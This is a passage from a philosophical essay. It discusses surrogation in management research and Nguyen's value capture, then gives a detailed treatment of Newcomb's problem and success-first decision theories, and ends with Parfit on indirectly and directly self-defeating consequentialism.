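A later experiment is weaker because it lacks that check. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asked 80 online workers to imagine running a city's water treatment plant and choose among nine cheaper ways of treating the water. All nine met the official standard, but the savings could come with lower quality, which could harm people who were very old, very young or ill. Half the participants received a fixed $5 for the decision, and the rest received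 a bonus equal to 20% of the plant's savings, converted at a set rate. On the nine-option scale, the average choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with the bonus. Telling participants that the city council was rigid or flexible made no significant difference.

The bonus had a large effect, about one standard deviation, which Akinyele interprets as surrogation. But a participant who fully understood the risk to the water could have made the same choice for the money. The experiment shows that people respond to bonuses, but it doesn't show whether they forgot what the plant was for.

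Pay may not be necessary at all. Another study, *Surrogation*, found that managers surrogate when a measure is merely present, without any link to their pay. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, may be an example outside business. Its creators published it with a long report explaining how much it oversimplified. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whom Nguyen cites, governments largely ignored the report and became intent on raising their rank, although no money or other concrete reward depended on it. (Prestige did, so this is not quite a case without incentives.)

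The first experiments suggest that companies can reduce surrogation by paying managers on several measures. In a second study, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that managers surrogated less if they had chosen the strategy themselves. To their surprise, deliberating about the strategy without choosing it did not help. Perhaps managers who choose a strategy remember their reasons for it.

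Jeremiah Bentley, another accounting researcher, found that surrogation also fell when people could explain their decisions in words. His experiments suggest one way gaming can change beliefs. People paid according to a measure first distort their decisions to raise it. They then come to believe that the measure matters more for the real outcome than they had thought, possibly because this makes their behaviour easier to accept.

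In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business*, Michael Schrage argues that critics blame the numbers for what managers do with them, which he compares to "blaming speedometers for drunk driving". He thinks executives should answer for the measures they choose. Schrage was criticising an article by Michael Harris and Bill Tayler, one of the researchers who named surrogation, that discusses the bank Wells Fargo. The bank's strategy was to build long-term relationships with customers, which it measured by how many products each customer held. Under pressure to raise that number, employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for.

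Schrage is largely right about Wells Fargo. Employees who opened accounts without permission can hardly have thought they were building good relationships with customers, and their managers had set the targets. The experiments partly support him too, because they show that a company can weaken surrogation by changing how it pays and consults people. Harris and Tayler themselves recommend using several measures, in the version of their article that the NZ Herald reprinted. But if the mere presence of a measure can mislead people, good management will not remove the problem entirely. Law school applicants also have no manager, and nobody else is responsible for making sure that they look beyond the *U.S. News* list and think about what kind of lawyer they want to be.

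### By which standard it is a failure

The heart drugs in CAST failed because patients died, regardless of what their cardiologists believed about extra beats. It is harder to say what has gone wrong when an applicant wants only to attend the highest-ranked law school that will take her, gets in, and is delighted, because she has succeeded by her own standard.

Her earlier goals are an unreliable standard for judging her, because people's values often change for the better. Nguyen spent his first two decades thinking that exercise meant burning calories on a treadmill, and nobody would call his climbing a failure for not serving that goal. Someone who had never valued exercise may be better off for having picked up the habit from a step counter. Many applicants also have no settled earlier goal to compare with, because they first saw the ranking while they were still working out what they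 wanted.

The judgement is easier if the person still says they hold the original goal. Nguyen describes academics who say, sincerely, that they care about truth and understanding, but who judge each article by its citations and the status of the journal. He calls this *application capture*, because the measure changes how they apply the value but not how they describe it. Such a person can fail by a standard she accepts. A colleague who found that her most cited article explains nothing could expect her to mind.

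For someone whose values have changed completely, Nguyen's argument relies on how well her life goes. That standard is independent of the ranking but hard to apply. He points out that people with captured values can be wholehearted and energetic, like a businessman who cares only about money. If engagement is the sign that a value fits, the businessman's value seems to fit him. Nguyen could reply that the businessman would have been happier with richer values, but nobody can observe the life he did not lead. The argument gives a good reason to expect that values designed for everyone will suit many people badly, but it cannot show that this is true of any particular person. Adjusting one's values isn't always an improvement either, since people sometimes lower a standard just because it is hard to meet.

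The effects on other people are easier to judge. If a school stops training lawyers for a poor neighbourhood in order to rise four places, people there may go to court without a lawyer. That is a loss even if the dean, faculty and students have all come to believe that a law school's purpose is to rank highly. Like the untreated illness that the health-risk software missed, it remains when the definition of success changes. We can condemn a school's change of goals for harming others without settling whose idea of a good education is correct, but this standard is little help in judging an applicant whose choice mainly affects herself.

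In Nguyen's example, he would use a step counter for a few months, then ask whether he felt better and moved more easily, and give up the counter if he did not. An applicant could do the same with rank, perhaps by visiting a lower-ranked school and noticing whether she wanted to stay. This works only if she still cares about something besides rank, so it is better done early.

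## Newcomb's problem and what it is for a decision theory to succeed

In Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment about rational choice, the goal is to leave with as much money as possible. Philosophers agree on that goal, but since 1969 they have disagreed about which choice achieves it.

A player faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1 million or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or take both. Earlier, a predictor studied her and predicted her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. He is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. The player knows all this, and nobody can change the contents now.

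The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). Nozick noticed that almost everyone found the answer obvious but that people were split about evenly on which answer was right. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one, according to *Newcomb's problem* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

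### Two ways to calculate

| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under *evidential decision theory*, the player weights each outcome by how likely it is given that she makes the choice in question. If she takes one box, the predictor has probably foreseen it:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
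- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Under *causal decision theory*, she considers only what her choice can bring about. It cannot affect the contents of the opaque box, so she uses the same probability p that the million is there for both choices:

- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is $1,000 better whatever p is. In general, let each K be a possible state of the world that the player cannot influence, and let V(A, K) be the value of choosing A if K is the case. An evidential theorist maximises Σ P(K | A) × V(A, K), and a causal theorist maximises Σ P(K) × V(A, K).

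The theories conflict even when the predictor is much less accurate. With these payoffs, the evidential calculation favours taking one box whenever his accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

If many people play, those who take one box will average $990,000 and those who take both will average $11,000. One-boxers therefore ask two-boxers why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, replied for the two-boxers that they never had a choice about the million. It wasn't there when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He quoted Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who had concluded that if a good predictor rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich.

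The philosopher James Joyce imagined a conversation between Rachel, who takes the extra $1,000, and Irene, who refuses it and is a millionaire. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the type to refuse. Rachel can say yes, because the predictor would then have given her a million dollars. She is wishing for Irene's opportunities, and she can still think Irene should have taken the $1,000 along with the million.

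Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, supports this reply with a similar game in which an observer puts the million in the opaque box for anyone who has blue eyes. Suppose blue-eyed people happen to take one box and everyone else takes both. The blue-eyed players get rich, but they each waste $1,000. Wells argues that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem also get rich because of something about them, perhaps a feature of their brains that the predictor detected, and not because they chose well.

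In Read the Sequences' *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that the predictor rewards anyone he expects to take one box, whatever their genes or method of reasoning. Yudkowsky thinks it makes no sense to call someone irrational while envying only her choice. This does differ from the game with blue eyes, where a player who knows her own eye colour learns nothing about the money from her choice. But Rachel envies Irene for more than her choice, since making the same choice on the day would almost certainly have left Rachel with an empty box.

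Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* sets out the disagreement as a dialogue. Its predictor is right 90% of the time, while the table gives the average winnings for a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

| Opaque box filled as it is for | Average from taking one | Average from taking both |
|---|---|---|
| People who take one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| People who take both | $10,000 | $11,000 |

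One-boxers compare $990,000 with $11,000. Two-boxers think the only fair comparison is between figures in the same row, where the players have the same opportunities. Gallow's two-boxer concludes that a rational person is one who creates more wealth, not one who ends up with more.

Her first version of this rule makes either choice look irrational in another game. A predictor who is 80% reliable leaves $100 behind whichever of two doors he expects the player not to choose. People who choose the black door average $20, but they would have averaged $80 from the white door with the money where it was. The reverse is true for people who choose the white door. The simple rule of equal opportunities therefore needs more work, and the two-boxer tries to find a fairer comparison.

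Lewis thought the argument about riches ended in a standoff. By a one-boxer's standards, no predictor could openly make irrational people rich. Suppose a predictor announces that he will give a million to anyone he expects to choose irrationally by evidential standards. Evidential theorists must count a choice as rational if it is very likely to come with a million, so he cannot keep his promise. Bales (2018) also concludes in *Richness and rationality* that the argument does not settle the matter.

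### Greene's experiment

The philosopher Preston Greene explains the disagreement differently. In *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), he compares a decision theorist to a researcher who tests a drug by changing one thing and observing its effects. In Newcomb's problem, there are two things the theorist could change.

If the experiment tests *acts*, the researcher holds the prediction fixed and varies only the player's choice. Taking both boxes then always yields $1,000 more. If it tests *decision theories*, one group of players follows a theory that recommends taking one box, and another follows a theory that recommends taking both. The predictor studies each group and fills the boxes accordingly, so the first group averages $990,000 and the second $11,000.

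Both experiments measure causes and effects, so someone who cares only about causation can still favour one box if she thinks decision theories are the proper thing to test. Greene calls a theory designed to do well in the second experiment a *success-first* theory.

These are thought experiments, and they face an immediate difficulty. A choice is usually judged by what the player believes, and her beliefs may be false. Nozick's original player only has great confidence in the predictor. If that confidence is misplaced, one-boxers may not get rich at all. Greene deals with this in three steps:

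1. Describe everything in the player's beliefs that matters to the decision.
2. Imagine a situation in which those beliefs are accurate. For example, if she is 99% confident in a prediction, such predictions come true 99% of the time.
3. Work out the average result for each act, or for each decision theory.

He also assumes that players can calculate without limit, because otherwise a player's slow arithmetic would count against a good theory. His last condition is that rewards must not depend on which theory the player holds. A demon who kills everyone who accepts causal decision theory gives us no reason to reject it, just as poisoning the patients who took a flu drug would not show that the drug is worse than a placebo. In Schwarz's milder example, a dinner host serves fine food to causal theorists and rotten meat to evidential theorists. Newcomb's problem meets Greene's condition because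 the predictor responds to the choice he expects, not to the theory behind it.

Greene tests theories instead of acts because it would be odd for rationality to be a handicap. Suppose two people have the same goals and abilities, accurate beliefs and equal luck. If one of them still tends to do better, it is natural to think that she decides more rationally.

A causal theorist can accept the result of the second experiment and still take both boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* points out that becoming a person who takes one box, before the prediction is made, would *cause* the predictor to put the million in the opaque box, so she should become one if she can. Yudkowsky adds that an AI able to rewrite its own program would do so if it expected to face the problem. Causal decision theory can therefore recommend that people stop following it, as some ethical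 theories can. But once the boxes are in front of her, a causal theorist will still think it a mistake to leave $1,000 behind. Greene's experiment shows which theory is more profitable to hold. It doesn't establish that taking one box is rational without the further premise, which two-boxers deny, that a rational act is whatever the most successful theory recommends.

### Transparent boxes and a smoker's gene

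Greene's standard can also count against evidential decision theory. If both boxes are transparent, the player sees whether the million is there before she chooses, so her choice gives her no further evidence about the contents. Evidential and causal theorists will then each take both boxes, and the predictor, having foreseen this, usually leaves them only $1,000. Someone who would take only one box whatever she saw usually gets the million, but in about one game in a hundred she sees that the box is empty, takes only that box anyway, and gets nothing.

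A one-boxer who accepts evidential theory may not want to call such people rational. Gallow's one-boxer replies that players who see different contents have different evidence and so face different choices, which makes comparing their winnings unfair. In the original problem, she and the two-boxer have the same evidence. The reply is consistent, but whether two players face "the same choice" must then depend on what they know about the boxes and not on what is actually in them, and two-boxers will ask why the contents don't count.

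The *smoking lesion* problem tests a success-first theory from the other direction. Susan enjoys smoking and believes it is correlated with lung cancer only because some people have a condition that tends to cause both. Smoking doesn't raise her risk, whether or not she has the condition. Most philosophers think she should smoke. A simple evidential calculation may favour not smoking, since smoking would be evidence that she has the condition. Some evidential theorists answer that she can already feel her desire to smoke, so acting on it would give her no further evidence.

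In Greene's experiment, neither Susan's choice nor her decision theory affects who develops the condition, so a theory that recommends against smoking only deprives people of a pleasure. Greene therefore requires a good success-first theory to recommend smoking in this case and taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

The same reasoning lets Greene answer Wells's blue-eyes game. A player's decision theory doesn't affect her eye colour, so players do better with a theory that recommends taking both boxes. Newcomb's problem differs only if a player's theory helps determine what the predictor finds. Greene accepts that if the predictor made his prediction before the player was born, the experiment no longer tests her decision theory but whatever produced her.

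Greene examines three earlier theories meant to combine rationality with success:

- David Gauthier proposed that if a plan was best at some earlier time, the player should carry out its later steps. He didn't specify the earlier time. One box was the best plan before the prediction, and both boxes was the best plan after it.
- Edward McClennen's *resolute chooser* sticks to plans she has actually made. This helps if someone warned her about the game before the prediction. In the usual story, she hears of it too late to have made a plan.
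- Christopher Meacham's agent follows the plan she *would* have chosen using the beliefs she started with, before she had any evidence. To handle the smoking case, Greene says, she must choose that plan on causal grounds. She therefore has to ask how likely it is that the prediction still lies ahead. If the chance is below one in a thousand, a possible million is worth less than a certain $1,000, and she should plan to take both.

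Greene doubts that anyone could say what that last probability is. In his 2013 dissertation, *Rationality and Success*, he favoured a theory that judges plans from "the beginning", but in 2018 he found none of the three earlier theories fully satisfactory. He suggested that *functional decision theory*, in which agents ask what follows if their method of deciding produces a given answer, might avoid the difficulty about time.

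### Who chooses the problems

Comparing decision theories requires a suitable set of decisions to test them on. Horwich (1985) pointed out in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that causal and evidential theorists make the same choices in normal circumstances. Everyday decisions therefore can't distinguish the two theories, and the results depend on unusual cases that philosophers have invented, often to make one theory look bad.

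*Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) describes a case that poses a problem for evidential decision theorists. A player sees how a fair coin lands, but a demon does not. She then says "up" or "down", and the demon guesses how the coin landed. He has already predicted, almost infallibly, what she will say after heads and after tails, and he uses these predictions to interpret her answer. If he predicted the same answer for heads and tails, he guesses at random. The table shows how many points she wins.

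| Coin | Player says | Demon guesses right | Demon guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 28 | 40 |
| Tails | Down | 44 | 0 |

After heads everyone says "up". After tails, an evidential theorist reasons that if she says "up", the demon has foreseen it and will guess at random, which gives her 34 on average. If she says "down", he has foreseen that too and will guess tails, which gives her 44, so she says "down". But a player who says "up" after heads and "down" after tails always reveals how the coin landed, so she wins 40 or 44 and averages 42.

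A follower of one causal theory, also proposed by Gallow, looks at what she would gain from each answer under each prediction. After tails, "up" is 12 points better if the demon predicted "up", and "down" is 4 points better if he predicted "down". She says "up". The demon never learns anything from her, and she averages 127. (Other causal theorists would say "down", because causal decision theory is now a family of theories that differ on cases like this.)

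Now suppose the prize is 50 instead of 400. The causal player's average falls to 39.5 while the evidential player's stays at 42, so the evidential player is now the richer one. The change reversed the verdict even though it has nothing to do with the players' disagreement, since the prize is available only after heads, when both say "up".

Weatherson concludes that evidential theorists cannot rely on the argument about riches. He does not extend this conclusion to theories, such as Greene's, that reject the usual focus on consequences still open to the player. By Greene's standard, the player should follow the better plan, so after tails she should say "up" if the prize for heads is 400 and "down" if it is 50, even though she can no longer win either prize. This is consistent, but many people will find it strange.

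Wells argues against evidential decision theory with a case in which a fair coin decides what is in a box, so every player has the same opportunities. The box holds either a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The player can take it free or pay $3,000 for it, and paying is plainly foolish. A predictor who knows the contents has set a light, using a rule that depends on whether he expected her to pay. If the light is on and she pays, the rule implies that the box contains the cheque, so she is sure to gain $3,000. If the light is on and she takes the box free, it has a one-in-three chance of containing the bill, and she gains about $2,670 on average. An evidential theorist would therefore pay, and she would also pay if the light were off. Foreseeing this, she spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light and then takes the box free. She loses $1,000 on average, while a causal theorist looks at the light,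 takes the box free and gains $1,000 on average.

The evidential theorist Arif Ahmed objects that the two players aren't in the same position at the start, since each knows she will later reason differently from the other. Weatherson replies that this is also true of Newcomb's problem, where a two-boxer expects an empty box and a one-boxer expects a full one. If such differences make a comparison unfair, the one-boxers' original argument fails too.

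Causal theorists also lose in some cases. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two in which they voluntarily give up money. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every suitable experiment. He could average each theory's results over many problems, but he would then need to decide how much weight to give each problem, and nobody knows how often a person is likely to face each one.

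### Whether success can be necessary or sufficient

Gauthier and McClennen use success both to reject standard theories and to establish their own, so they treat success as necessary and sufficient for rationality. Verbeek (2007), in *Justifying Rational Choice*, argues that it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

The easy examples involve luck. Suppose someone who cares only about average winnings can have $1 for certain or a 10% chance of $100. The gamble is worth $10 on average, so she should take it, even though she will get nothing nine times out of ten. Whether she wins or loses doesn't determine whether her choice was rational. Greene avoids this objection because he compares averages.

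He has more difficulty with the question of who defines success. Verbeek discusses David Velleman's argument that almost any rule succeeds by its own standard if its supporters may define success. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each of two people does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. A rule of always cooperating is perfectly successful here if success means making an effort to cooperate.

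Even if one-boxers and two-boxers agree to measure success in money, they can still disagree about who succeeds in Newcomb's problem. A one-boxer can define the successful player as the one who leaves with the most money, and a two-boxer as the one who gets the most from the boxes as the predictor left them. Wells makes a similar objection to the premise that a choice is rational if and only if it has the highest expected return. If we calculate that return the way evidential decision theorists do, the premise just restates their theory.

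Verbeek compares the two views of success to two kinds of procedure. He says Gauthier and McClennen treat rational choice as a pure procedure, meaning that following it is both necessary and sufficient for success. Rawls would call such a procedure perfect, unless success just meant following it, as in Velleman's example. Verbeek thinks rational choice is an imperfect procedure, like careful reasoning about what to believe. He still gives success some role, since nobody should follow a method she realises will fail.

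His other examples concern people whose preferences change. Mark, a boy who finds girls repulsive, has noticed that older boys lose this attitude. He could enrol in an all-male boarding school to make sure that he never spends time with girls. That would be a success by his present preferences but a failure by his later ones. Verbeek thinks he should do nothing and let his preferences change. But a person who would most like to try an addictive drug once and then stop, and who knows she would not stop, should protect herself from her later preferences. To tell these cases apart, we need to know *why* the preferences change, which we can't learn by counting successes. This doesn't affect Newcomb's problem, where the player wants the same thing throughout, but it does limit the scope of a success-first theory.

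### How the predictor knows

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that philosophers often declare one theory better than another without saying how they measure performance. He proposes imagining that a government imposes one theory on a whole population, perhaps through schools, and comparing the average results under each theory. On this measure, which theory does best in Newcomb's problem depends on how strongly people's theory affects the prediction.

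Suppose a government teaches everyone to take one box. If the predictor interviews people after the lessons, nearly all of them will find the million. But if he relies on a gene that used to be correlated with taking one box, the lessons won't change what is in the boxes, and everyone they persuade to switch to one box will lose $1,000. In both cases he could have been right 99% of the time before the lessons. In the second case his accuracy then falls, much as Goodhart's monetary equations failed when governments relied on them. We can't tell the two cases apart by observing that one-boxers are rich, so we have to know how the predictor works.

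Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a real predictor could be accurate enough to make the two theories disagree, using statistical patterns in facts such as a person's age and grades. He thinks that people who picture such a predictor at work will see that they should take both boxes. But he argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the player's thoughts. If a simulated mind is conscious, a player can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation. Her choice may then cause the predictor to fill the box, so even a causal theorist should take only one. This second argument depends on a disputed view of consciousness, and on a simulated player caring about money that only the original can spend.

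If the predictor in Neal's realistic case is right 60% of the time, one-boxers average $600,000 and two-boxers $401,000, so one-boxers can still ask two-boxers why they aren't rich. But if the predictor uses only facts that a player's decision theory does not affect, such as her age, both of Greene's experiments favour taking two boxes. Both favour taking one box if the player's own deliberation may be the simulation the predictor uses to decide whether to fill it. The experiments give different results when the predictor detects which theory the player holds but her choice comes too late to change what he did.

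## Consequentialism and theories that defeat their own aims

A causal decision theorist who expects to face Newcomb's predictor has reason to turn herself into someone who takes one box. A similar situation can arise in ethics. *Act consequentialism* is the view that an act is right if and only if its consequences are at least as good as those of any alternative. Someone who accepts this view may do more good if she stops trying to follow it.

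Consequentialists disagree about what makes an outcome good. Utilitarians count only benefits and burdens, but other consequentialists also treat inequality, deception or betrayal as bad, as Parfit (1984) points out in *Reasons and Persons*. When the results are uncertain, a consequentialist multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds the products. In one of Parfit's examples, a rescuer who goes west has a one-in-four chance of saving 100 people and will otherwise save 20. If she goes east, she will certainly save 30. The expected number saved by going west is 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 20 = 40, so she should go west.

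Consequentialists define success independently of how people make decisions. If a rescuer's choice saves the same people, it is equally successful whether she made it by calculating or by tossing a coin. Consequentialists can therefore ask whether people who aim at the best outcome bring it about.

### Why trying to do the most good can do less

Parfit gives two reasons why they may not. People deceive themselves, and someone who wants a rival dead can easily come to believe the death would be for the best. Outcomes will therefore be better if people have a strong aversion to killing, even when they think a killing would do some good.

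The other reason applies even to people who never make mistakes. Parfit imagines a world of "pure do-gooders", who always try to make the outcome as good as possible. Most happiness comes from acting on strong desires, such as love for particular people or the wish to do one's work well. Pure do-gooders would rarely act on these desires, because they would spend most of their time trying to improve the world as a whole. They might choose the best available act every time and still be much less happy than people with ordinary attachments.

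Parfit thought this was probably true but did not try to prove it. The claim is about what would happen if everyone were a pure do-gooder. But he accepted that one more pure do-gooder might well improve the world as it is, since there is so much suffering that a person could fairly easily prevent. A rich person can therefore hardly use the argument as an excuse for keeping her money.

### Indirect and direct self-defeat

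Parfit calls a theory *indirectly* self-defeating when people achieve its aims less well because they try to achieve them, or because they are disposed to try. This can happen to one person. Suppose a driver whose car has broken down in the desert promises a stranger a reward for a lift home. The driver never does anything he believes will be worse for himself, and he can't lie convincingly. The stranger can tell that he won't pay once he is home, and leaves him in the desert overnight. The driver would have done better for himself if he had been disposed to keep his promise. It can also happen to a group, as it would in a world of pure do-gooders who together did less good because they were always disposed to try to do the most good.

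A theory is *directly* self-defeating when people successfully do what it requires and thereby achieve its aims less well than they could have. Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, gives an example with one person, a Russian nobleman who always acts on his present preferences. At 20 he is a left-winger and signs away $50,000 of a future inheritance to left-wing causes. At 60 he is a right-winger and gives $50,000 to right-wing causes. The gifts cancel out, and at both ages he would have preferred making neither gift to making both.

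The best-known collective case is the *Prisoner's Dilemma*. The police hold Andy and Betty in separate cells for a bank robbery, and each must either stay silent or betray the other. The table shows their sentences in years.

| | Betty stays silent | Betty betrays Andy |
|---|---|---|
| Andy stays silent | Andy 1, Betty 1 | Andy 10, Betty 0 |
| Andy betrays Betty | Andy 0, Betty 10 | Andy 7, Betty 7 |

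If Betty stays silent, Andy saves himself one year in prison by betraying her. If she betrays him, he saves three years by betraying her too. Under a theory that each person should do what is best for themselves, Andy should therefore betray Betty whatever she does, and Betty should betray Andy. They then serve seven years each, when they could have served one year each if both had stayed silent.

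Two utilitarians who wanted to minimise the total time in prison would avoid this result. If Betty stays silent, the total is 2 years if Andy stays silent and 10 if he betrays her. If Betty betrays him, the total is 10 years if he stays silent and 14 if he betrays her too. Andy should therefore stay silent whatever Betty does, and the same reasoning applies to her. Consequentialists escape the dilemma because they all have the same aim, whereas Andy and Betty each want to protect themselves.

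A shared aim doesn't prevent every failure of this kind. Fullhart describes two surgeons, Slice and Patch, who can save a patient only by operating together. If just one turned up, the patient would have false hopes and a more agonising death. Each surgeon has a sick child at home and knows that the other will stay away, whatever he himself does. So each does the most good he can by staying with his child, and the patient dies. The surgeons would also have satisfied consequentialism if both had gone to the hospital, so the theory can defeat itself here but won't necessarily. Parfit considers this less objectionable than a case like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where following the theory is certain to produce the worse result.

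### A criterion of rightness and a way of deciding

Consequentialists usually answer the charge of indirect self-defeat by distinguishing a *criterion of rightness*, which is what makes an act right, from a *decision procedure*, which is how people should choose. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued that happiness may be the test of right action even if people produce more of it by aiming at other things.

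Suppose that on 100 occasions a woman thinks she would do more good by breaking a promise than by keeping it. On 40 of them she is right, and breaking the promise would add one unit of benefit. On the other 60 she is wrong, and breaking it would lose two units. If she acts on her judgement every time, she produces 80 fewer units of benefit than if she kept every promise (40 − 120 = −80). She should therefore make a habit of keeping her promises, even though by the consequentialist criterion she should have broken 40 of them.

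Parfit defends consequentialism in the same way. If a world of pure do-gooders would be worse than one where people have ordinary attachments, then consequentialism implies that it would be wrong for people to make themselves pure do-gooders. The bad results would come from disregarding the theory, so they would not be an objection to it.

Peter Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" applies this distinction. He doesn't normally think about whether his acts have the best consequences. He visits a friend in hospital, for example, because she is his friend. But he would not act for such reasons if doing so kept his life from meeting the consequentialist standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022), such a person occasionally checks his life against the standard.

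Ord (2005), in *Consequentialism and decision procedures*, notes that texts on consequentialism usually mention this reply only briefly, though it may imply that consequentialists should stop calculating altogether. *How to be a consequentialist about everything* (Ord, 2008) develops *global consequentialism*, which judges acts, motives, rules, institutions and ways of deciding directly by their consequences. A rule consequentialist, by contrast, judges rules by their consequences but judges an act by whether it complies with the best rules. Ord adds that we must specify the role in which we are judging something. For example, the best motives for Jane to have need not be the best ones for Rochester to try to instil in her.

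The blog post *Ord on global consequentialism* (2009) objects that the extension has little content. People can disagree about whether they should always do the act with the best results, since someone might think a promise matters more. But once we know which climate would have the best results, nothing is left to dispute about which climate is "right", and the post says the same of decision procedures. This is a fair criticism of Ord's use of words like "should" for everything, but it does not undermine the standard reply. The woman with the promises needs to know only which habit would work best, because adopting a habit is an act, and act consequentialism already covers acts.

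### Love, blame and secrecy

In another of Parfit's examples, a consequentialist called Clare can either benefit her child or do much more good for a stranger. She helps her child because she loves him. This is wrong by her own theory, but it would also be wrong to make herself stop loving him, since parents who love their children make the world better overall. Parfit calls what she does "blameless wrongdoing", and thinks she need not feel remorse or resolve to act differently next time.

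Critics say it is inconsistent to approve of a motive and condemn the act that follows from it. Greaves (2020) defends the global view against this objection in *Global consequentialism*. *Self-Defeat, Publicity, and Incoherence* (2002), a doctoral dissertation, agrees with the critics about indirect theories and concludes that their incoherence makes them unacceptable, but it defends theories that tell people to maximise directly. Clare's two judgements don't contradict each other, because one compares two ways of spending an afternoon and the other compares two kinds of parent, though she can't satisfy both.

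Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, asks what "wrong" can mean if Clare is fully responsible for her act but deserves no blame. It may mean only that something else would have had better results, but people ordinarily mean more than that when they call an act wrong. Elsewhere, Parfit does separate blame from results. He would blame a doctor who gave a treatment that was very likely to kill the patient, even if it happened to save them. But that example depends on what the doctor could have known, and Clare knows exactly what she is doing. Adams seems right that Parfit has changed the meaning of "wrong".

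Another worry is that people who follow the indirect advice lose touch with the reasons for their own actions. Parfit calls a theory *self-effacing* if it implies that people should not believe it. Such a theory might justify a woman's visit to a friend in hospital by the visit's effects on general happiness, while she believes that friendship is reason enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry replies that people can argue well without knowing the rules of logic, and nobody thinks this alienates them from their arguments. That is reassuring about people who have never considered the theory, but Railton's consequentialist has, so he knows that his loyalty to his friend is conditional. However, the condition concerns how he lives as a whole, so he needn't ask before each visit whether a stranger would benefit more.

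If the theory is self-effacing, the few people who believe it may also have reason to keep it from everyone else. Sidgwick was inclined to accept this. Parfit was inclined to think that consequentialists could be open about their theory, but argued that it might be true even if nobody should believe it. Adams agrees that this can happen in nuclear physics, where a true finding might be too dangerous to publish. He thinks morality is different, because calling a kind of conduct wrong partly means that society should generally discourage it openly. A consequentialist could reject this account of what "wrong" means. Or she could accept it and say that her theory is about what people have most reason to do, but then she would no longer be offering a theory of morality.

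### Choosing how to choose

*On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008) argues that the standard reply does not solve the problem. Indirect consequentialists choose decision procedures or dispositions by their expected results, just as direct consequentialists choose acts. Whatever makes people bad at choosing acts can also make them bad at choosing procedures or dispositions, so the theory still defeats itself.

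How much this matters depends on why people choose badly. The woman with the promises may misjudge them because she is in a hurry or badly wants to do something else that day. She can avoid both problems by reviewing her past promises on a quiet evening and settling on a rule. But if she overrates her own judgement, she will probably do so on the quiet evening too, and choose a rule with a generous exception for herself. The objection therefore holds only for some errors, and even then it shows only that people can't use the theory well. To conclude that the theory is false, we would have to add that a true moral theory must be one people can use successfully.

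### Whether direct self-defeat is a fault

Distinguishing a criterion from a decision procedure can't resolve direct self-defeat, because people in those cases are already doing what the criterion requires. Fullhart argues that direct self-defeat is no reason to reject a theory. He considers whether such a theory can be consistent, guide action, and serve as a standard for criticism.

Fullhart argues that it is consistent to hold that Andy should betray Betty, that Betty should betray Andy, and that the two of them should not betray each other, because these judgements concern different sets of options. In what Fullhart calls the Act Perspective, we ask what Andy should do and treat Betty's choice as part of his circumstances. In the Pattern Perspective, we ask what they should do together, so her choice is also one of the choices we are evaluating. Similarly, the best seat left for a late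 guest may not be the one she would have had in the best seating plan.

Andy still has to choose, and Fullhart thinks that only the Act Perspective should guide him, because it uses everything he knows. He illustrates this with a dictatorship that controls 100,000 citizens through electronic bracelets. One afternoon the bracelets fail, and the citizens have no time to confer. If everyone removes their bracelet, the regime will fall, but if anyone keeps theirs on, those who removed theirs will be tortured for years and then executed. Even if each citizen were 99.99% likely to remove theirs, independently of the rest, the chance that all the others would do so is 0.9999^99,999, or about 1 in 22,000. So any one citizen should keep hers on, even though it would be best for everyone to remove theirs.

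Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer is a harder case for Fullhart. A man wears a device that gives him an electric current, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may go up one setting and receive $10,000, and the extra pain is so slight that he always prefers to take the money. At 1,000 he has $10 million and would gladly give it all back to be free of the pain. Many philosophers conclude that he should plan to stop somewhere and keep to the plan. Fullhart replies that wherever the man plans to stop, he will prefer to go one setting further, so the Pattern Perspective gives him no coherent advice either. On this reply the fault lies in the man's preferences, but a plan to stay at 0 would at least spare him a result that he ranks below never having started.

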